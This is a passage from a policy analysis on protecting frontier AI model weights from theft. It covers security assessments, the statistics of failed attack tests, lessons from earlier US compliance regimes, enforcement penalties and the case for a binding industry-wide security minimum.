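The assessor next records the exceptions, meaning every place where Alder doesn't meet the requirement or uses a substitute. Each entry needs the affected system, how a thief could exploit the exception, any temporary protection, the person responsible and a deadline. Counting exceptions can mislead, because 40 missing labels matter less than one unencrypted backup. Two minor exceptions can also combine into a serious one. The shared login and an unmonitored backup server might each be tolerable alone, but together they let one employee copy the weights without anyone knowing who did it.

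The report to the regulator should state separately which controls were present and how likely they are to stop the named attacker, because a single "pass" doesn't distinguish between the two. The company should be able to correct errors in a draft, but if it can negotiate the wording in private, the regulator may never learn how serious a finding was. The assessor can avoid this by sending the same draft to the regulator and the company, and attaching the company's objections to the final version.

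Finally, the assessor should recheck any reported fix by repeating the original attack and then trying a variation on it. Alder may report that it has fixed a flaw when it has only blocked the exact technique the testers used.

### What ten failed attacks prove

If attack attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of reaching the weights, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A company whose defences would let in a comparable attacker 26 percent of the time therefore still has about a 5 percent chance of stopping all ten attacks in a ten-attack test.

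Statisticians call this value of *p* the 95 percent upper bound. After *n* failures and no successes, it is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26 percent |
| 30 | 10 percent |
| 100 | 3 percent |
| 299 | 1 percent |

An assessor would need to see 14 failed attacks in a row to support even RAND's lowest feasibility score, a chance of success of at most 20 percent, at this level of confidence. After 30 failed attacks, the true success rate could still be almost 10 percent. At that rate, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once.

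The upper bound reflects only the test results, and the real rate may be close to zero. An assessor who knows that the weights are on an isolated network has other reasons for confidence. But tests alone would need 299 attempts to support a 1 percent limit, and no assessor could realistically run that many.

Even ten independent attempts are hard to arrange. Mitch and colleagues checked the websites of several commercial testing firms and found that engagements typically last two to three months. Ten of them in a row would take 20 to 30 months, and by the end Alder would be running different software. If the same firm does all ten, it will probably miss the same things each time.

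The testers would also have to be comparable to the attacker that the rule names. For SL3, they can come fairly close, because a company could hire a team much like RAND's OC3 attacker, but it can't hire one like OC4. Five testers working for three months put in 15 person-months, while the hundred specialists in RAND's OC4 attacker put in 1,200 over a year, 80 times as much.

Hired testers differ from a state in more than effort, because they have to obey the law and their contract. They can't blackmail an engineer, place an agent in the company two years in advance or break into a chip supplier that hasn't agreed to take part. A state can do all of these things, and it may know of flaws in common software that nobody else has discovered. The upper bound from a failed test therefore applies only to attackers who work under the same limits as the testers. The test report should state those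 limits next to the result, for example: "Five testers spent three months on each attempt and did not try bribery or attacks on suppliers."

Government teams narrow the gap. Some draw on classified intelligence to imitate the methods of Chinese or Russian services, according to Mitch and colleagues. The US cybersecurity agency CISA once spent eight months testing a single federal agency. Alder can also skip the slow first stage of breaking in by giving its testers an employee's account and seeing how far they get. This tests the inner defences against an attacker who has already got in, as a state probably would, but it doesn't measure how hard it would be to get in.

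### Where older regimes broke down

Mitch and colleagues say they compared seven American security regimes, although their overview lists eight. They also reviewed published research and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025. Few of the interviewees worked at AI companies at the time, and some officials were reluctant to talk during the change of administration.

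They conclude that a working regime needs four things: a leading body with enough authority, money and expertise; security requirements that companies can understand; a way to verify compliance; and a means of enforcement. When one of these is weak, companies comply less and leave more gaps.

Verification was the weak part of HIPAA, the US law that protects medical records. The law covers more than a million health care providers, insurers and related organisations. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) at first relied mainly on these organisations to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample of them, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. Between 2010 and 2023 its investigative staff shrank by 30 percent, to 60 people at one point, while complaints and incidents rose.

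The audits were also too narrow. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (2024) examined them after a rise in successful cyberattacks on health care organisations. The audits checked only eight of 180 requirements, according to Healthcare IT News' *OCR's HIPAA audit program lacked mettle, OIG says*. Two of the eight dealt with security, and both were administrative duties to analyse and manage risks, so an auditor could complete an audit without testing technical or physical safeguards such as logins and door locks. The department produced 207 final audit reports from 2016 to 2020, about one for every 5,000 organisations covered by HIPAA.

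After the audits, HHS didn't require the organisations to correct the problems its auditors found, and it rarely opened a further review when those problems were serious, according to Healthcare Dive. As of November 2024, HHS had carried out no audits since 2017, according to Axios' *HHS enforcement of health data privacy is lacking* (2024).

A regulator of frontier developers would have perhaps a dozen companies to cover, so it could assess each one in full. It could still make the mistake of favouring quick checks, such as confirming encryption settings in an afternoon, over slower ones, such as spending weeks assessing an insider-threat programme. A rule can prevent this by requiring the assessor to cover every requirement within a fixed period and to set a deadline for resolving every finding.

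The electricity industry had standards that nobody could enforce. In 1965 a blackout cut power to more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. Government investigators recommended voluntary reliability measures, which led the industry to create a body called NERC. Some companies didn't fully follow NERC's standards, and it couldn't force them to. It asked for legal powers, which Congress granted in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout.

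That change took 40 years, even though everyone notices a blackout. The theft of model weights can go unnoticed, so lawmakers who put off enforcement can't count on a visible disaster to prompt them to add it later.

Defence contractors are the third case. The 2019 audits mentioned earlier also found weak handling of software flaws and poor protection of sensitive information. The Pentagon has since required many contractors to pass an independent assessment before they are eligible for contracts.

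These cases are good evidence that companies overstate their compliance when nobody checks, but much weaker evidence that audits prevent theft, because the auditors counted missing safeguards rather than successful attacks.

### Choosing who checks

Self-attestation is the cheapest option and is useful between assessments, especially if a named executive has to sign the statement and faces a penalty for lying. Given the experience with hospitals and defence contractors, relying on it alone would be careless.

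Developers usually pay the private firms that assess them. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the audit's result, but an auditor may still go easy on a developer in the hope of being hired again. There are so few frontier developers that losing one as a client could cost a specialist firm much of its income. The regulator could weaken this incentive by choosing the assessor itself, perhaps from those that California's new scheme will recognise, and charging the developer for the work. It could also limit how many years in a row a firm may assess the same developer.

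Assessors who also give advice face another conflict of interest. In many of the regimes that Mitch and colleagues reviewed, auditors also help companies interpret the rules and close gaps. This improves security, but an assessor who designed Alder's key management system has a reason not to find fault with it later. The rule could bar assessors from assessing anything they helped build, while still letting them explain requirements.

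Government teams don't depend on developers for income, and those in the US already test defence contractors free of charge. But there are too few of these teams. Mitch and colleagues describe chronic problems with staffing and retention, and CISA lost some of its attack testers in early 2025. If 12 developers each had an eight-month test every year, the government would need eight teams that did nothing else.

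Clearing private experts to work with classified intelligence would take time to help. The agency that investigates applicants had a substantial backlog in 2025, and only US citizens can get a clearance, which may exclude some of the people who know AI systems best. Developers also have reasons to hesitate about a government team, which would see valuable trade secrets and might find problems that lead to more regulation. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with joint exercises, in which the attackers work openly with the company's defenders. These exercises are good for finding gaps, but they can't show whether the defenders would notice a real intruder.

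Given the shortage, it makes sense to have private assessors check the listed controls and run attack tests up to SL3, and to reserve government teams for developers that must withstand attacks by states. The regulator could also repeat a few private assessments each year, partly to find out which assessors miss problems.

### Keeping the assessment from helping a thief

An assessor with wide access and a list of unfixed flaws is an attractive target. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) maps the risks created by outsiders who test how models behave, and a security assessor creates much the same ones. The study, which Google supported, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It leaves out regulators, and its risk ratings are expert judgements.

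Hurel and colleagues rate access to a model's internal parts as a high risk for theft. They also warn that access to the servers is the hardest kind to detect and revoke, so a thief could use an assessor's forgotten account for months. Test results can reveal known weaknesses and the defences against them.

Giving outsiders access has led to leaks before, although neither of these examples involved a security audit. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. In 2025 attackers stole an outside chatbot's login tokens and used them to take large amounts of data from companies that had connected the chatbot to their Salesforce systems.

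The assessor can do most of the assessment without access to the weights. Alder could create a worthless file of the same size, protect it in exactly the same way and ask the testers to steal that. This works only if the protection is identical, which the assessor has to confirm first. Where the assessor still needs access to the weights, Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware security keys, accounts that expire automatically and a check of the assessor's own security before it gets access.

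Raw evidence should stay at Alder. The assessor can take away a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. If the regulator needs to re-examine the evidence later, it can visit Alder and use the fingerprints to confirm that the files haven't changed.

Different readers need different amounts of detail about the findings. The public could see the required level, the systems covered, the date, the overall result and the number of serious findings past their deadline. The regulator also needs the individual findings. The exact steps of a successful attack are useful mainly to the people fixing the flaw, so the record of those steps can stay on the company's premises.

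Publishing even the bare fact that a company did not meet SL3 could help thieves choose a target, so a regulator could reasonably withhold the result until the company fixes the problem or misses its deadline. Keeping the result secret permanently would remove outside pressure. HHS publishes medical data breaches that affect more than 500 people, and the US nuclear regulator posts its enforcement actions online. Mitch and colleagues think publicity works best where customers or courts can punish a company. For weight security, the customer most likely to react is probably a government department choosing a supplier.

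### Fines, repairs and suspension

Most of the regimes that Mitch and colleagues studied give a company time to repair a fault before imposing penalties. One of their illustrative schemes for AI developers does the same, giving a developer 30 days to fix a critical failure and 90 days to fix a moderate one, with monthly progress checks. If the developer missed the deadline, fines would start at $100,000 for a moderate violation and at $10 million for a critical one, plus, for example, $5 million a day until the developer fixed the problem. The regulator could also halt training or deployment.

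A corrective plan gets the fault fixed, but ninety days is a long time to leave a known route to the weights open. The plan should therefore include temporary protection from the first day, such as taking an exposed backup offline.

Fixed fines are quick and predictable, but a rich company may choose to pay them rather than comply. The illustrative scheme would cap total fines at a share of annual revenue, such as 2 percent. A company with revenue of $500 million would reach its $10 million cap on the first day of a critical violation, so the daily fines would add nothing. A company with revenue of $20 billion would reach its $400 million cap after 78 days of daily fines. After that, the regulator would need a stronger measure than fines.

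Suspension directly protects the weights if it requires the company to keep the affected copies offline until it passes a recheck, rather than only halting sales. If those copies run the company's main product, the order also gives it a strong commercial reason to fix the fault quickly. The regulator should have to show that the fault gives attackers a realistic way to reach the weights, because an outage could harm customers who depend on the service.

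The rule also has to define what counts as a violation. If every successful test attack led to a fine, developers would press for short tests by mediocre testers. It would be better to penalise developers for hiding a weakness or failing to fix it. A clause could read: "A successful test attack is not in itself a violation. The developer shall report the weakness to the regulator within 72 hours, protect the affected copies at once and remove the weakness within 30 days."

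## Deciding whether one standard should bind every frontier developer

Defence contracts cover only suppliers, California's law covers only companies above a revenue threshold, and the EU code lets each signatory choose its own security goal. A single minimum standard for every frontier developer would close these gaps, but companies with very different models and budgets would all have to pay to meet it.

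### Why a company may spend too little

A developer pays the full cost of protecting its weights but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose better security costs a company $200 million a year and cuts its yearly chance of theft from 7 percent to 2 percent. A theft would cost the company $1 billion and other people $9 billion. On average, the upgrade saves the company $50 million a year, which is less than it costs, but saves the company and other people $500 million combined. These figures are invented, but a company has this problem whenever outsiders would bear most of the harm.

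Competition adds to the problem because a rival can spend the same $200 million on training. Mitch and colleagues warn that developers may hold back on security if they believe their peers aren't investing in it. A common requirement removes that reason for holding back if each company trusts the others to comply.

Anthropic, for example, used to say that it would itself adopt protection at about RAND's SL4 once its models became capable enough. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that since February 2026 the company's safety policy has included this level only as a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

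Anthropic's explanation isn't neutral evidence, because a company that wants to spend less also has a motive to blame its competitors. Its earlier promise was also less firm than it looked. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, the policy always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. Still, Williams and Freund think the problem is real, and conclude that Anthropic, by its own reasoning, should push harder for regulation.

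The opposing view is that companies already have good reasons to protect their most valuable property, and the money and expertise to do it. This is convincing for theft by a competitor or a criminal gang, because the developer could lose customers, but less so for theft by a foreign intelligence service, which might use the model secretly without taking any customers.

### One weak developer among five

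If a stolen copy spreads a dangerous capability, it matters little which company lost it. Suppose five developers have equally capable models, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of theft a year. The chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 percent. If one of the five has a 20 percent chance instead, the chance of at least one theft rises to 1 − (0.98⁴ × 0.8), or about 26 percent.

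| Yearly chance of theft at each developer | At least one theft in a year | At least one in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Five at 2 percent | 10 percent | 40 percent |
| Four at 2 percent, one at 20 percent | 26 percent | 78 percent |
| Four at 0.5 percent, one at 20 percent | 22 percent | 70 percent |
| Four at zero, one at 20 percent | 20 percent | 67 percent |

The inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. With these inputs, if the four careful developers cut their risk by three quarters, the total would fall by less than five points. Bringing the fifth developer up to their original standard would lower the total by about 17 points.

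Attackers choose their targets, so better security at four companies might send more thieves to the fifth. But if all five shared a supplier, such as a cloud company that rented them servers, thefts from them would tend to happen together. That would make a year with at least one theft less likely, but a year with several more likely.

The assumption that the five models are equally dangerous is the most open to dispute. If the developer with the weakest security is also two years behind, a thief may gain little beyond what anyone can already download. The argument for binding every developer is therefore strongest when their models are close in capability.

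### A scale, a minimum and a minimum that rises

Developers could all be required to report their security on the same scale without having to meet a minimum level. A developer at SL2 would then comply as fully as one at SL4. Even that would be an improvement. Mitch and colleagues point out that the published frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft draw on a mixture of standards, including SP 800-53, SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and RAND's levels. In the example above, a shared scale would help customers and regulators identify the developer at 20 percent, but wouldn't oblige it to improve.

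A shared minimum would require developers with weak security to improve, but it would have to suit both the most and the least dangerous models. If the minimum were SL4, a developer whose model is barely more capable than those anyone can download would have to pay for defences against foreign spies. If it were SL3, a model that could help design a new pathogen would be exposed to fairly routine state espionage.

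A drafter can avoid this choice by tying the required security level to what the model can do. A hypothetical clause might read: "Every frontier developer shall protect its weights against attackers of OC3 capability. If a model could replace the scarce experts needed to make a new biological weapon, its developer shall protect the weights against attackers of OC4 capability." This rule binds every developer, but its cost falls mainly on those with the most dangerous models.

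A rising minimum gives developers a reason not to discover that their models are dangerous. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's old policy had this problem because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. A legal duty would strengthen this incentive, so someone other than the developer should run or check the tests.

Training compute is harder to argue about. One of Mitch and colleagues' illustrative schemes puts models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in the top tier, those between 10²³ and 10²⁶ in the middle, and the rest at the bottom. But compute becomes a worse guide to capability as algorithms improve. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved an estimated every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take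 10²⁶ in about 27 months, and a new model with that capability could fall into the middle tier. A regulator could use compute to decide which models to test, and the test results to set the security level.

### Objections to a binding minimum

People who would rather regulate AI's uses than the technology want developers to be free from "burdensome licensing regimes and thickets of technical standards", as *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) summarises their view. Strong security does slow research, and *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that SL5 could take five years of research and massive investment. Supporters of a minimum standard can reply that it would slow all covered companies, so none would fall behind the others. This doesn't answer someone who thinks slower progress is a loss in itself, for example because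 it delays new medicines. For that person, how much security the standard requires matters more than whether every developer must meet it, and SL3 is much easier to defend than SL5.

Staff vetting is a particular worry because AI companies rely heavily on foreign-born researchers, some of whom can't get a US security clearance. Mitch and colleagues describe a lighter alternative, in which a company submits the names of people in sensitive roles and a federal agency returns a pass or fail. Chemical plants once had to screen staff against a terrorism watchlist, and the programme identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. But such a check can wrongly flag people, and it would probably miss an employee who is careless or in debt.

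Smaller companies fear that only their richest competitors could afford to comply, and experience with defence contracts gives this fear some support. Many businesses, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, told officials and researchers that security rules were a significant barrier to defence work, and some stayed out of it.

The usual approach is to bind only developers above a certain size. Ball and Ramakrishnan want frontier AI laws to cover large developers rather than particular models, which suits weight security because the same staff and networks often handle all of a company's models. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's proposed federal framework would cover a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The spending test would cover a heavily funded start-up whose revenue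 is below California's threshold.

A thief gains as much from a small company's model as from a large company's if the two are equally capable. Where a small developer is at the frontier, helping it comply would be better than exempting it. The US government already offers small defence contractors free advice and training when it can't relax the requirements.

Another objection is that a list of controls would go out of date and wouldn't suit every company's infrastructure. A common minimum could address both problems by specifying the kind of attacker developers must defend against and allowing equivalent controls.

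A security team might also object that a published minimum lets thieves see exactly what they have to beat. If every developer installs the same product to comply, one flaw in it could expose them all. The regulator can publish the class of attacker that developers must withstand and keep the detailed tests confidential, as the nuclear regulator does. It can also accept several products for the same purpose and report common weaknesses without naming companies. Thieves would still learn roughly how strong the defences are, but they can often find that out anyway by probing.

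Developers that publish their weights raise a different problem, because a closed developer could reasonably ask why it should pay to guard a capability that somebody else will soon give away. As Just Security notes, nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its weights openly in January 2025. How much security helps depends on how soon a comparable open model appears. Representative George Whitesides, quoted in MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, argues that each month without theft gives the country another month to build safeguards. Good security therefore provides about a year if open models trail closed ones by a year, but very little time if they trail by a month. The duty to secure a model's weights should end once an equally capable model is public, much as it does under the EU code.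 A separate rule should cover whether a company may publish a dangerous model at all.

A national rule may also fail to cover foreign developers. If the developer at 20 percent is abroad, a national minimum for the other four can't bring the total risk below 20 percent. Opponents add that strict rules could let Chinese companies overtake American ones, but theft could give a foreign rival the same advantage much faster, and The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* describes the American lead as narrow. A national rule can protect that lead, but only an international agreement can address weak security at a developer abroad.

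Better security could intensify competition between countries. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* suggests that winning a race to build advanced AI is worth more if the loser can't steal the winner's model. The paper presents this effect as plausible rather than likely. Successful voluntary security would carry the same risk, so it doesn't count specifically against a binding minimum.

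### RAND's four options

Mitch and colleagues compare four ways to improve security across the industry. Congress could create a regulator that enforces standards on developers according to the risk of their models. The government could require developers to get a security authorisation before federal agencies use their models, which would need new purchasing rules but no new statute. An industry consortium could certify companies that voluntarily join and agree to follow its decisions. Or companies could regulate themselves while the government offered intelligence, attack tests, staff vetting and help with standards.

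| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Self-regulation with public support | Low | Low | Light |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, since they had no data on how secure companies would become under each option. They rated how well each option minimises the burden, and the last column reverses those ratings to show the burden itself. Some ratings are debatable. For example, industry certification is a light burden in the main comparison but a moderate one in a more detailed comparison in the same report.

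The security rating also combines how strict an option is with how many companies it covers. The federal authorisation would require the equivalent of SL5 for models that handle Secret and Top Secret data. The government-enforced standards would aim lower, at about SL3 to SL4, but they get the higher rating because developers of high-risk models couldn't opt out. In the five-developer example, an authorisation scheme would leave the total near 26 percent if the weakest company didn't want government customers.

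The organisers of a voluntary scheme also have a reason to keep its requirements modest, because companies will leave or never join if it asks for too much. But companies that write their own rules may take them more seriously, and may know which measures give the most protection for the money. Government enforcement could encourage companies to do only the minimum, and officials may lack the expertise to keep up.

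Congress could combine these options. It could make SL3 binding on every frontier developer, have agencies require stronger security from suppliers whose models handle classified data, and let an industry body write and update the controls. This would burden developers more than a voluntary scheme would, but companies without sensitive government work wouldn't have to pay for SL5.

### Published proposals for a common standard

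Anthropic recommends that protection across the industry rise with capability. For models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, it asks for precautions against opportunistic theft. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to create new weapons of this kind, it recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", and a similar level once AI can automate the work of large research teams.

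These are recommendations, and for both kinds of weapon Anthropic promises only to keep its protections at least as strong as they are now. It would follow the recommendations if it had a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. In the long run, it wants third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. It also wants countries to align their rules. Under a credible shared regime, it suggests, companies would have fewer attackers to defend against because they wouldn't need to treat one another as threats to their weights.

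*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, focuses on models that companies use internally, including versions without safety guardrails and models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. Companies would list all their internal models, use an automated process to find those that need a full risk assessment, and identify any that pose more risk than their leading public model. Those models would need protection that could stop at least an OC4 attacker. The essay estimates that frontier companies are now at about SL3, so they would need stronger security than they have.

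The essay proposes that companies make the commitment jointly in their safety policies. They would then be less afraid of acting alone, but each could still withdraw. The proposal also compares an internal model with the same company's public one, so two equally dangerous models could get different protection at different companies. A binding version would need to use the same reference point for every company.

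The essay cites several incidents at Anthropic as evidence of poor security. In one, in April 2026, unauthorised users reportedly reached the company's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. The essay doesn't report that anyone took the weights. The incident suggests weak control of ordinary access, which developers should fix well before they try to stop a foreign state.

War on the Rocks (2025) argues that governments should treat frontier AI companies as strategic national assets, because disclosure alone won't make them secure. That implies protecting them from attacks by states, so a law based on this idea would probably need to require SL4 or SL5.

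Legislators have also moved towards common rules. California published recommendations in November that include safety and security standards for developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal proposals that would create a regulator with power to block dangerous models. Either could lead to a minimum for weight security if the drafters specify an attacker that developers must withstand or a security level they must meet.

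### The facts in dispute

Supporters and opponents disagree most about how much harm a stolen model could do. Mitch and colleagues conclude that strict government standards may be justified if frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, and that lighter arrangements may be enough if the risk is moderate. There is little precedent to settle the question. In 2023, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time called fears of such threats "preposterously ridiculous", while other developers have strengthened their security because of what their models might help people do. Testing models without their safeguards would give better evidence than either side's general expectations, since a thief can remove them.

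The two sides also differ over what companies would do without a law. If the leading developers are already near SL3, a binding SL3 standard would require little change from them and would mainly affect those that lag behind. Anthropic's retreat from a commitment to SL4 suggests that market incentives are less likely to produce that level. A law is therefore most needed at SL4, but it would be harder to write because experts disagree about which SL4 controls would work.

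How much a common minimum standard would achieve depends on how far weaker developers and open models trail the leaders. If a poorly protected company has a model almost as good as the best, exempting it could undo much of the other companies' security work. If open models are almost as good as closed ones, even perfect compliance would protect little for long. These gaps may be small for programming and large for biology, so a regulator should measure them separately for each dangerous capability.

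The effect on research speed is the least documented of these facts. RAND estimates how long it takes to adopt SL3, but not how much it would slow research afterwards. Developers could find out by moving one research team to SL4 conditions and comparing how long its experiments take before and after. If they published the results, legislators wouldn't have to rely on the companies' warnings about delay or the security experts' assurances.
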